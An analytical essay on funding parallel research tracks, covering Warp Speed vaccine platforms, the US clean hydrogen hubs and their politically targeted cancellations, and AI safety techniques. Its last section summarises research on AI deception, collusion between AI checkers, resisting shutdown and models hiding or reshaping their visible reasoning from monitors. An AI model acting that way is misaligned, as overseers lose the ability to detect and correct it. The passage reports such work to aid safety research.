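The CARES Act (*Public Law 116–136*) put about $27 billion into a health emergency fund in March 2020. The money could pay for almost anything useful against the virus, including vaccines, drugs, tests and hospital capacity, and it remained available until September 2024. The Act's only guidance on vaccine technology was a phrase about "prioritizing platform-based technologies with U.S.-based manufacturing capabilities". A platform is a method of making vaccines that developers can adapt to a new virus by changing one component. The Act did not name any platforms, set a minimum number of candidates, reserve a share of the money for each or define success.

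The Act was more specific about manufacturing and buying. It required at least $3.5 billion to go to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the health department's agency for developing emergency medicines, to make and buy vaccines, drugs and tests. BARDA could spend this money on building or renovating private factories. The Secretary of Health also had to buy vaccines developed with the Act's money, in whatever quantity he judged adequate. A company that took federal funds therefore knew the government would buy its vaccine if it worked, but not how many doses.

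A month later, Congress was much more precise about money for Covid tests. The *Paycheck Protection Program and Health Care Enhancement Act* (2020) provided $25 billion for them and divided up much of it in the text. For example, the National Cancer Institute received at least $306 million for work on antibody tests. Congress could have done little more than guess at similar shares for vaccine platforms, because the first human trials had only just begun.

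The CARES Act also let the health department move money between its accounts, for example from the emergency fund to the National Institutes of Health. It had to consult the White House budget office and give the appropriations committees ten days' notice. Every 60 days it had to send them an updated spending plan, with a list of new contracts above $5 million.

Officials did not always follow these rules. By April 2020 Congress had set aside $175 billion to compensate hospitals and other providers for their costs and lost revenue. In March 2021 the news site STAT reported that the administration had used about $10 billion of this for Warp Speed contracts, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. KFF, a health research organization, cites a GAO figure of $8 billion for vaccines and treatments. The Independent reported that officials spent the money directly from the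 hospital fund, which avoided the notice required for a transfer. The need for speed may have justified the spending, but officials did not ask Congress for more money, as they could have.

By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), but it paid much of this later. The Congressional Research Service (2021) cited an earlier count in which officials had committed $13.3 billion for vaccines and paid out $1.28 billion.

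### How officials chose the candidates

Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, was Warp Speed's chief adviser. He and his colleague Matthew Hepburn explained their selection rule in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines*. Slaoui and Hepburn (2020) required promising data from the laboratory or early human trials. A candidate also had to be able to start a large trial between July and November 2020 and produce results by the middle of 2021. Its developer had to show that it could reliably make more than 100 million doses by then. Finally, the vaccine had to use one of four platforms:

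- **mRNA:** genetic instructions that make the body's own cells produce a protein from the surface of the coronavirus.
- **Non-replicating vector:** a different virus, altered so that it cannot multiply, which carries the gene for that protein into cells.
- **Protein with adjuvant:** the protein itself, with an added ingredient that strengthens the immune response.
- **Replicating vector:** a weakened virus that carries the gene and can still multiply.

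Slaoui and Hepburn planned to back two candidates on each platform, eight in all. If one platform failed, the programme would still have the others, and if one company had trouble, another would be using the same platform. They also thought that different platforms might suit different groups, such as children and older adults.

Operation Warp Speed never filled the two places for replicating vectors. BARDA separately gave $38 million for a vaccine of this type from Merck and the research organization IAVI, but the developers dropped it in January 2021 because it was not effective enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021). That left six candidates on three platforms. The table gives GAO's figures for money committed by March 2021 and the Congressional Research Service's list of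 early efficacy results. The efficacy results come from different trials, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Developer | Platform | Money committed ($ billion) | Early efficacy | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 6.0 | 95% | Authorized December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 5.3 | 94.5% | Authorized December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Non-replicating vector | 2.1 | 72% | Authorized February 2021, withdrawn 2023 |
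| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Non-replicating vector | 1.6 | 70% | Never authorized, but widely used abroad |
| Novavax | Protein | 1.6 | 95.6% | Authorized July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | 2.2 | None yet | Never authorized; Europe approved a later version |

Another $1.5 billion went to other companies, mainly for production capacity and for supplies such as vials and syringes. This was a fairly safe investment, because the country would need these supplies whichever vaccine succeeded.

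Vaccine development usually takes ten years or more, partly because companies wait for one stage to succeed before paying for the next. Warp Speed paid for several stages at once. Companies prepared sites for their large trials while they were still seeking permission for the first small ones, and they equipped factories and hired staff before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The main risk was financial, since the government might have to throw away millions of useless doses. The trials were still large, with 30,000 to 50,000 participants planned for each.

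Deliveries started more slowly than promised. In May 2020 Slaoui predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of the year, which BioCentury, a biotechnology news service, called too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Providers had given only about 5.5 million doses by then, according to GAO. But manufacturers had released about 227 million doses by the end of March 2021 and were adding around 28 million a week. At that rate, they could easily meet the later target of 300 million doses by the middle of 2021.

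### How many candidates were worth funding

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), a group of economists that included the Nobel laureate Michael Kremer, tried to work out how much governments should spend to speed up vaccination. In *Market Design to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Supply*, they estimated that capacity to vaccinate 3 billion people a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 per course of vaccine. Governments were paying between $6 and $40 per course. Capacity for another billion people a year would bring widespread immunity more than four months sooner. That extra capacity was worth between $576 and $989 per course, still far more than the price.

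A company that receives $40 for a vaccine worth thousands of dollars has too little reason to build a factory before it knows whether the vaccine works. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) concluded that governments should pay for production capacity directly and bear most of the risk of failure, while still rewarding companies for speed. They thought governments had invested too little.

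The formula for the number of tracks gives a rough idea of how large the portfolio could have been. Suppose that an early vaccine was worth $1 trillion to the United States, which is probably cautious, and that each candidate cost $2 billion and had an independent 20% chance of success. Funding 21 candidates would then have been worthwhile. If each candidate still had a 20% chance of success but there was a 50% chance of a shared flaw, as in the earlier example, the number falls to ten.

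Warp Speed's six candidates look like too few by either calculation, but adding more helps much more if the candidates are independent. Going from six to 21 then raises the chance of at least one success from 74% to 99%. With the shared flaw, going from six to ten raises it only from 48% to just under 50%. Both calculations assume enough trial sites, volunteers and factories for all the candidates, but factory space was already scarce with six.

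### Why it worked

Everyone agreed in advance on what success meant. In each large trial, some participants received the vaccine and others a placebo, and researchers counted how many in each group fell ill. Efficacy is the share of illness that the vaccine prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness with vaccine ÷ rate of illness with placebo)

In Pfizer's trial, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, which was the same size, fell ill, which gives an efficacy of 95%. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had said that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective to receive emergency authorization, according to *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022). An independent monitoring board examined the data at points fixed beforehand, so a company could not stop its trial when the results happened to look good by chance.

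Warp Speed and the companies and government scientists it worked with also made the endpoints consistent across trials so officials could compare the vaccines. Pfizer and Moderna started their large trials on July 27 and had results in November because so many participants were catching the virus. A vaccine for a disease that infected fewer people would have needed a much longer trial.

This endpoint measured illness over a few months, so it could not show how long protection would last or how well the vaccines would stop the virus from spreading. The trials were also too small to detect very rare side effects. In April 2021 the government paused the Janssen vaccine after six reports of a severe type of blood clot among nearly 7 million doses given. At that rate, a trial of 40,000 people would probably have included no cases.

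Much of the science already existed. Researchers had studied a related coronavirus since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and the Defense Department's research agency had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million in 2013 to develop its mRNA platform. Officials told GAO that companies and government scientists had developed the core technology for all six vaccines before Warp Speed funded them. The programme mainly had to test and manufacture promising designs, which is much easier than looking for a first design that might work.

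The candidates' risks were also partly independent. Sanofi's first version produced too weak a response in older people, Novavax had trouble with manufacturing, and Janssen's vaccine caused rare clots, but none of these problems stopped the mRNA vaccines. However, all six candidates trained the immune system to recognize the same surface protein, the spike, so all six would have failed if immunity to it had not protected people.

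Vaccines from separate developers also shared suppliers. According to GAO's list of manufacturers, Emergent BioSolutions produced the main ingredient for both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021, workers at its Baltimore plant contaminated Janssen's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's and ruined up to 15 million doses. A government that checks its tracks for correlated failure should therefore look at factories and equipment as well as scientific ideas.

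### The guaranteed buyer

Operation Warp Speed used both research funding, which pays for work whether or not it succeeds, and advance purchase agreements, which commit the government to buying a product that does not exist yet. The mix depended on what each company needed.

Pfizer's first agreement was close to a pure advance purchase. In July 2020 the government promised $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, or $19.50 each, but would pay only after the FDA had authorized or licensed the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered it. If Pfizer stopped developing the vaccine because it was unsafe or ineffective, the government could end the agreement at no cost.

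Moderna was a much smaller company that had never brought a product to market. The government paid for its trials and then ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each, with another $3 per dose if the vaccine received authorization by the end of January 2021. It paid Moderna before authorization, as the company met milestones, which helped with cash flow. It also had the option to buy up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each.

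The US government paid almost the same total per dose for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. The Congressional Research Service lists contracts worth $5.97 billion for 300 million Pfizer doses, or $19.90 per dose. Moderna's 300 million doses cost $4.94 billion, plus $954 million for development, or $19.65 per dose in all. The important difference was that Pfizer would have borne most of the loss if its vaccine had failed, whereas the government would have borne most of the loss on Moderna's.

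In return for taking that risk, the government also got more control. The other five companies let officials into their factories to watch production and spot problems. They also agreed to license their technology so that another manufacturer could produce a vaccine for the government if they stopped making it and could not supply enough doses. Pfizer accepted neither condition. Defense officials were not very worried about companies raising their prices, because they expected several vaccines to compete.

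Like a prize, an advance purchase needs an agreed endpoint and helps only companies that can finance the work until they are paid. Research funding can support a small company or an early idea, but the government loses the money if the idea fails. By using both, a government can support developers whether or not they can finance the work themselves.

### What Pfizer and the high success rate prove

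Pfizer's vaccine was the first to receive US authorization, and the company took no development money from Warp Speed, which is a good reason to doubt that research funding produced the first vaccine. Pfizer could afford its own trials, and its German partner, BioNTech, received up to €375 million from the German government. The US vaccine order reduced Pfizer's commercial risk, but the company might well have gone ahead without it.

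A single vaccine would still have left the country short of doses. Pfizer's 300 million doses were enough for 150 million people, and the United States had about 265 million adults. Moderna's 300 million doses were enough to cover the rest. The formula for parallel tracks counts only the first success, but in a shortage a second success can be worth nearly as much as the first. Officials also could not have known in the summer of 2020 that Pfizer would succeed.

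The objection that most of the candidates worked is harder to answer. Five of the six had shown good efficacy by March 2021. If each had started with an 80% chance of success, two independent candidates would have given a 96% chance of at least one success, and the other four would have added little except supply and protection against delays. But experts did not expect such good odds at the time. According to BioCentury, critics pointed out that nobody had taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in less than four years.

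Warp Speed offers little evidence about what happens when most approaches fail. Research on HIV vaccines may be a better guide. Scientists have tried several platforms since the 1980s, with large trials and a clear endpoint, but they still have no licensed vaccine because money and parallel trials could not make up for a missing scientific idea.

### The 2025 mRNA cancellations

On August 5, 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects at BARDA, worth nearly $500 million. In May it had cancelled Moderna's contract for pandemic flu vaccines, which the previous administration had expanded by about $590 million in January. These projects were meant to prepare for future pandemics and were not among the original Warp Speed contracts, but they used the same mRNA technology as Warp Speed's two fastest successful vaccines.

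The Health Secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against infections of the upper airways and that the department should fund vaccines that remained effective as viruses mutated. Protection against Covid infection had faded as the virus changed, but protection against severe illness lasted better. The main advantage of mRNA in a pandemic is that developers can produce a new vaccine quickly. If mRNA vaccines work less well against mutating viruses, that would be a good reason to fund other platforms as well, but a much weaker reason to stop funding mRNA, the fastest platform.

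In May the department had announced $500 million for a programme built around one older method, which uses chemically inactivated whole viruses, rather than simply spreading the money more widely. It let a few nearly finished mRNA contracts continue.

Kennedy had the same freedom to choose technologies that had let Slaoui choose mRNA five years earlier. The 2020 appropriation did not protect any platform, and its money was no longer available for new commitments after September 2024. A law that required at least three platforms would have preserved some variety, but the department could have complied without funding mRNA. To protect mRNA itself, Congress would have had to name it in March 2020, when no regulator had approved an mRNA vaccine for any disease.

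## The US hydrogen hubs and their required mix of energy sources

In Section 40314 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law in November 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to support at least four regional clean hydrogen hubs and to include fossil fuels, renewable power and nuclear power among their energy sources. The department chose seven hubs in 2023. In October 2025 it cancelled two of them, in California and the Pacific Northwest, and it later admitted in court that it had chosen which grants to cancel based on the politics of the recipients' states.

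Burning hydrogen releases no carbon dioxide, but most ways of making it do. Producers of clean hydrogen either split water with electricity (electrolysis) or make hydrogen from natural gas and store the carbon dioxide. The U.S. Department of Energy accepts hydrogen as clean if making one kilogram releases no more than 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide or its equivalent at the production site, according to its *Regional Clean Hydrogen Hubs*.

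### What section 40314 required

The provision, now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, defines a hub as a network of hydrogen producers, potential customers and connecting infrastructure, all close together. The department had 180 days to ask for proposals and a year after the closing date to choose at least four hubs. *Hydrogen Hubs and Demonstrating the Hydrogen Energy Value Chain* (Offutt, 2023) explains that Section 40314 authorized $8 billion for fiscal years 2022 to 2026 and that another part of the same act appropriated it. The hubs therefore avoided the gap between authorized and appropriated money that has troubled the National Science Foundation.

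At least one hub had to demonstrate hydrogen from fossil fuels, at least one from renewable energy and at least one from nuclear energy, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". The same qualification applies to three other rules. The hubs had to cover four uses of hydrogen (electricity generation, industry, heating and transport). Each had to be in a different region and use energy that was abundant there. At least two had to be in the regions with the most natural gas. The preference for hubs that would create lasting jobs for the most residents has no such qualification.

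Some flexibility made sense, because Congress could not know in 2021 whether anyone would propose a workable nuclear hub. But the section does not define "practicable" or require the Secretary of Energy to explain why a category has no hub. It also does not reserve a share of the money for each energy source, and one hub can fill several categories. The rules on variety apply when the Secretary selects the hubs, and the section contains no separate duty to preserve the mix afterwards.

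### The seven hubs

The department received 33 applications and offered to pay up to half the cost of each hub. Nearly half the applicants could have made hydrogen from fossil fuels, according to Oil & Gas Watch, an advocacy news site. In October 2023 the department announced seven finalists and a cap on the federal money for each. The caps totaled $7 billion, and the department planned to spend the other $1 billion on encouraging demand.

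| Hub | Ceiling ($ million) | Planned energy sources | Department's decision by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appalachian | 925 | Natural gas | Kept |
| California | 1,200 | Renewable power and biomass | Cancelled |
| Gulf Coast | 1,200 | Natural gas and renewable power | Kept |
| Heartland | 925 | Mixed, including wind | Kept |
| Mid-Atlantic | 750 | Renewable power, nuclear power and biogas | Kept |
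| Midwest | 1,000 | Natural gas, renewable power and nuclear power | Kept |
| Pacific Northwest | 1,000 | Renewable power | Cancelled |

The selected hubs covered all three categories. No hub relied on nuclear power alone, but two of the mixed hubs planned to use it. Federal money was a small part of the funding for the largest projects. The California Governor's Office (2026) puts the total value of the agreement that California's hub signed in July 2024 at $12.6 billion, about ten times the federal ceiling.

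### Technical doubts and regional interests

There is a technical case for the three categories. Making hydrogen from natural gas depends on the price of gas and on how much carbon dioxide the plant can capture. Wind and solar farms produce power irregularly, so costly electrolysis equipment may stand idle. Reactors run steadily but are expensive to build. Nobody knew in 2021 which source would be cheapest, and a setback for one would not necessarily hurt the others.

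Electricity from a reactor or a wind farm can split water in the same electrolysis equipment. Two of the three required categories, nuclear and renewable energy, can therefore share their main production technology, and both would suffer if that equipment stayed too expensive. A Congress concerned mainly with technical risk might have asked for different types of electrolysis equipment, or different ways of capturing carbon.

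The rest of the text suggests that regions and industries mattered at least as much. The section promises gas-producing regions two hubs but has no similar rule for the windiest regions or those with the most reactors. The next section of the U.S. Code requires a national hydrogen strategy, which must identify economic opportunities in the main shale gas regions and for nuclear plants that sell their power on the open market. These provisions fit the political pull on research programmes that Cohen and Noll described. Still, Congress might not have approved $8 billion without offering something to gas, nuclear and renewable producers.

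The hubs were also demonstrations of partly known technology, which limits the comparison with early research. Industry already made hydrogen from natural gas on a large scale, and electrolysis is more than two centuries old. A demonstration project is meant to show that a technology is feasible and reduce risk for later investors, according to the 2022 edition of Offutt's report for the Congressional Research Service. The department could describe each category in advance because engineers knew roughly what a gas-based or nuclear-based hub would look like. Legislators have much less information when they define categories for methods that nobody has made work.

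The hubs' most serious problem may be a lack of customers. A critic quoted by the Philadelphia magazine Grid argued that the hubs would find few buyers because other technologies could do nearly all the same jobs more cheaply. If so, all seven hubs could fail together, whatever energy sources they used. The required mix of energy sources gave almost no protection against this, though the rule on four different uses gave some.

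### The cancellations and the court cases

In May 2025 the department began a case-by-case review of about $15 billion in awards made under President Biden. On October 1, the first day of a government shutdown, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced on social media that the administration was cancelling nearly $8 billion in climate funding in sixteen states, all of which had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. The department put the total at 321 awards worth about $7.6 billion, including those for both West Coast hubs.

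Department officials said the projects did not adequately advance the nation's energy needs, were not economically viable and would not earn taxpayers a positive return. Those would be ordinary reasons to drop the two hubs if the department had compared them with the others and found them the weakest.

In July 2026 the department conceded in a court filing that it had chosen which grants to end "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration targeted California and other blue states for clean energy cuts* (2026). It also accepted that no programmatic, statutory, cost-reduction or performance-based factor explained why California's hub was included. RBN Energy, a consultancy, reported from the same filing that the review had marked 624 grants for termination. The department ended 284 of them in October and did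 not end the other 340. All but one of the 284 had a link to a state that had voted for Harris and had two senators aligned with the Democrats.

The first ruling on the cuts came in January 2026, in a case brought by the city of St Paul, Minnesota, and several nonprofit groups. Judge Amit Mehta found that the department had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids arbitrary differences in treatment. His order restored only the seven awards in the lawsuit, none of which was a hub, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright*. Some headlines wrongly suggested that it covered all $7.6 billion. In April the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said the department planned to appeal. Mehta restored eleven more awards in June, according to Farah and Marshall's *Court reinstates DOE grant funding in blue states* (2026).

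California's hub is involved in two other cases. One is a class action by University of California researchers, whose lawyers were due on November 17 to argue against the Energy Department's cancellations, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). In the other, thirteen states argue that the President cannot undo programmes that Congress created and funded. In July a judge let the states challenge the review policy and any future cancellations. Their claims over past cancellations, including the hub's, went on hold so that the government could appeal over which court should hear them, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. Wright*.

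### Whether the remaining hubs meet the law

In April 2026 the department told Congress that it would keep the other five hubs and almost $5 billion for them (Natter, 2026, *Trump admin to preserve billions in hydrogen funds pegged for termination*). On paper, these five still meet the law, because there are more than four of them and together they plan to use natural gas, renewable power and nuclear power.

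The mix has still become much less balanced. The two cancelled hubs were the only ones built entirely around renewable energy, and they accounted for $2.2 billion of the original $7 billion. The remaining hubs that use renewable power also use other sources and could shift towards them. The law would not prevent this, because it sets no minimum output or budget for renewable hydrogen.

The programme nearly fell below its legal minimum number of hubs. A 2025 department spreadsheet marked four hubs "cut" and three "keep", according to WHYY's *Philly area's MACH2 hydrogen hub funding could be on the chopping block*. One of the four was the Mid-Atlantic hub, which the department later kept. Parts of that hub are in Delaware and New Jersey, two of the sixteen states that lost grants, but it is based in Pennsylvania, which voted for Trump. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor and Republican senator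 Dave McCormick both defended it. In his statement *Energy Department Preserves Nearly $5 Billion for Hydrogen Hubs* (2026), McCormick emphasized the 41,000 jobs expected from the state's two hubs. Regional interests may have distorted the categories in 2021, but they also gave some hubs powerful defenders.

The five remaining hubs do not have secure funding either. Wright told the Senate in April that the department would fund the hubs in phases and check their progress, according to Plant Services' *U.S. Department of Energy has approved hydrogen manufacturing hubs in Pennsylvania*. In October, *Pennsylvania hydrogen hubs stall under Trump* (McCarthy, 2026) described Pennsylvania's two hubs as in limbo.

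### When a president may refuse to spend

Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. The Constitution is less clear about whether the President must spend what Congress has appropriated. After President Nixon refused to spend money on programmes he disliked, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which lets a president withhold money in two ways, both of which require him to notify Congress. He can propose a rescission, or permanent cancellation, and hold the money back for 45 days while Congress is in session, after which he must release it unless Congress has passed a law approving the rescission. He can also defer spending within the fiscal year for limited reasons, such as saving money through greater efficiency, but not because he opposes the programme.

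The administration argues that a president who proposes a rescission less than 45 days before the money expires can withhold it until then, even if Congress never votes. Seven states have sued over the $810 million that the administration tried to cancel this way in September 2026, calling the move "tantamount to theft", according to Law360's *States Sue Trump Over 'Theft' Of $810M Congressional Funds*.

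The 1974 Act offers less protection to any particular research track. An agency that cancels one hub and gives the money to another has still spent the appropriation on hubs. The states argue that the cuts were more than a change of recipients. They point out that the administration first asked Congress to take the money back, and they call the cancellations a back-up plan. Congress rescinded some uncommitted climate money but no significant part of the infrastructure act's funds, according to the complaint quoted in KEYT's *Attorney General sues Trump Administration over selective energy investment terminations* (2026).

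Money is safer once an agency has obligated it, meaning committed it through a binding agreement such as a signed grant. In July 2025 Congress repealed a climate fund and took back whatever the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not obligated. The agency then ended a $7 billion solar programme, although it had promised all the money to about 60 recipients. In September 2026 two federal judges ruled this unlawful, but neither directly ordered the agency to restore the grants (Arizona Daily Star, *Arizona, Hopi may regain $181M in solar grants*). In August a divided appeals court had also rejected the agency's attempt to reclaim another $20 billion from the same fund over a policy disagreement (Lawrence, 2026, *$20B in federal climate grants unblocked by appeals court*).

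Even a recipient with a strong case may have to wait years. The Supreme Court has sent claims over cancelled grants to the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restart a programme. In June a judge in Washington State dismissed a suit over the solar grants for this reason. The trial in the Court of Federal Claims will not begin until August 2027, two years after the cancellation. A payment that late may compensate a university, but by then the research team will probably have broken up.

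Constitutional claims can stay in the ordinary federal courts, which can restore a grant much sooner. In the University of California case, agencies had searched grant applications for words such as "diversity". Lawyers for the researchers say the search flagged a project on how leaf diversity affects aquatic insects. An appeals court held that the government may choose which programmes to fund but may not punish researchers for their viewpoint. The administration replied that the ruling would limit its control over billions of dollars. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court turns down Trump's plan to cut off UC research grants* (2026). The refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not bind courts elsewhere in the country.

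These claims depend on an unusually bad motive. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, Judge Mehta called the St Paul case "unique" and said that political considerations do not by themselves make a decision unconstitutional. Claudia Polsky, a lawyer for the California researchers, accepts that an administration may favour oil, coal and nuclear power over clean energy. If the department had openly ended both West Coast hubs because it disliked renewable hydrogen, the equal protection argument would have been much weaker. The hubs' defenders would have had to rely more on what Congress had ordered, which was only one renewable hub, to the extent practicable.

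## Whether AI safety approaches fail independently

Congress required the hydrogen hubs to use a mix of energy sources, but a shortage of customers could have caused every hub to fail. A mandate for AI safety research would have the same defect if its programmes looked different but depended on the same assumptions. The methods that AI companies use most seem to share most of their known weaknesses. If some of the less developed methods failed, it would probably be for different reasons, but they cost more to use.

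### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026; first posted in 2025) compares seven techniques for alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The paper starts from defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail at once. Like parallel research tracks, these protections help much less if they share weaknesses.

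Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings instead. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's judgements, and the stronger model sometimes outperforms its supervisor.

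The other four are less established as ways of making AI safe. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, uses the combined result to train a better AI, and repeats. Representation engineers look for the activity inside a model that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it. Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

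Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. They chose seven that could affect many techniques at once:

- Safety tax: developers will not accept what safety costs them, usually in lost performance.
- Capability growth: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Early deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
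- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general, as researchers found when they trained models to write insecure code.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Bad generalization: a model behaves well in training but not in unfamiliar situations.

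Dung and Mai asked whether each technique relies on something that the condition would remove. RLHF relies on people being able to judge answers, so it fails when a model's work is too advanced for them. RLHF uses no AI raters, so the model has none to collude with. Debate is designed for systems more capable than the judge, but Dung and Mai think this has a limit, since a gorilla could not judge a debate between humans. In the table, "yes" means they consider the technique vulnerable.

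| Technique | Safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
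| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share five weaknesses, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have all the same weaknesses. A government that funded all three would get little more protection than it would from funding one. Bad generalization affects every technique assessed except Scientist AI.

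### What Dung and Mai would fund

Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the three techniques that companies can easily adopt would be risky. They would often favour a technique that fails for different reasons from the others over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve, such as designs for systems that do not resist shutdown, in case such resistance becomes a serious problem.

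Dung and Mai give priority to Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which avoid most of the listed failures but have a high safety tax. A company that adopted either would risk falling behind its competitors, so they think publicly financed programmes may be better placed to develop them. They consider Scientist AI the more practical of the two because it does not depend on human labelling and has no obvious limit on performance. They also want more research on combining debate with representation engineering, which leading companies could do themselves, and on how models generalize from alignment training.

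The techniques with the lowest safety tax are also the most likely to fail together. Companies have a commercial reason to use RLHF, for example, because it makes a model more helpful as well as safer. Left to themselves, they will probably choose techniques with the same weaknesses. Dasgupta and Maskin predicted similar clustering among researchers who compete for a single reward. Public money can therefore help most where companies have little reason to invest.

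A publicly funded technique could work and still go unused because it makes products worse. The US government ran the chemical weapons plants itself, so it could use whatever its research produced. A law on AI safety research would also have to give companies a reason to use the results, or require them to.

### How far to trust the comparison

The table summarises arguments by Dung and Mai, who ran no experiments and call their analysis highly exploratory. They assume that RLAIF is vulnerable to emergent misalignment because it resembles RLHF. The original study of emergent misalignment mainly used OpenAI's models, and nobody outside the company knows whether it trained them with RLAIF.

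Dung and Mai's text also differs from their table in places. They call capability growth a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table marks it as unclear. For iterated amplification, they warn of both deception and collusion, but the table has "no" for both. Counting these gives iterated amplification four weaknesses instead of two, while representation engineering has two if the high safety tax is not counted. The case for prioritizing iterated amplification is then weak. Dung and Mai also write in their discussion that representation engineering avoids bad generalization, which contradicts both their table and their detailed analysis.

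The table's entries for representation engineering look optimistic. Dung and Mai expect the technique to work on systems of any capability because it finds the internal activity that drives a behaviour, but a more capable model might represent things in ways that today's tools miss. They acknowledge elsewhere that the technique could fail if important behaviours have no stable internal representation, but this is not one of the seven failure modes. Because the table leaves out weaknesses specific to one technique, it can make an unusual method look safer than it is.

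These problems do not change the best-supported finding, which is about the three easy techniques. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair in the table with no weakness in common, even if every unclear entry turns out to be a "yes". They would probably make a better pair of tracks than RLHF and RLAIF, though both may fail.

Defence in depth also differs from a research portfolio in how many successes it needs. The formula for parallel tracks assumes that one success solves the problem. Dung and Mai doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so a government might need to combine two or three successful ones. Additional tracks would then remain valuable after the first one succeeded, as a second vaccine did when doses were scarce.

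### Shared reliance on written reasoning

Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which could catch a badly trained system before it does serious harm. These methods add variety because they can work even if training has failed. However, many of them depend on models writing out their reasoning as they work, so that a human or another AI can check it for signs of trouble.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests leading models, explained in its May 2026 report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that safety increasingly depends on oversight. The report drew on 25 expert interviews. Overseers audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. A legislature could fund these as three separate programmes, but all three would lose evidence if models' written reasoning became less informative.

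AI systems seem to be getting harder to monitor. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows when asked. The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI had expected. AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

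Earlier evidence was more reassuring. OpenAI and several universities used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether 13 models could change how they wrote their reasoning when told to. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer systems have since overtaken.

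Interpretability research does not depend on what a model writes about its own reasoning, so a portfolio that included it could still have one source of evidence if the written reasoning became useless.

Safety research programmes may also be starting to depend on the same AI models. In August 2026, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, compared with less than 1% in February. The figures are from a letter that AISI's leaders sent to the prime minister on November 30, as reported by the business magazine Inc. Russia. AISI's leaders warned in the letter that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them. Separate safety teams that used the same model for their experiments could all repeat its mistakes.

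### Three ways to divide the field

A law that names its research tracks needs a list of approaches, but the main surveys of AI safety research divide the field differently. The Singapore Consensus, by Song and colleagues, follows the stages of building and running a system, while Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, by Shah and colleagues, starts with the sources of harm.

| Source | Basis for division | Main categories |
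|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Stage of the work | Assessing risks, developing systems, controlling them after release |
| Shah and colleagues | Source of harm | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks |
| Dung and Mai | How the technique works | Learning from feedback, scalable oversight, interpretability, safety by design |

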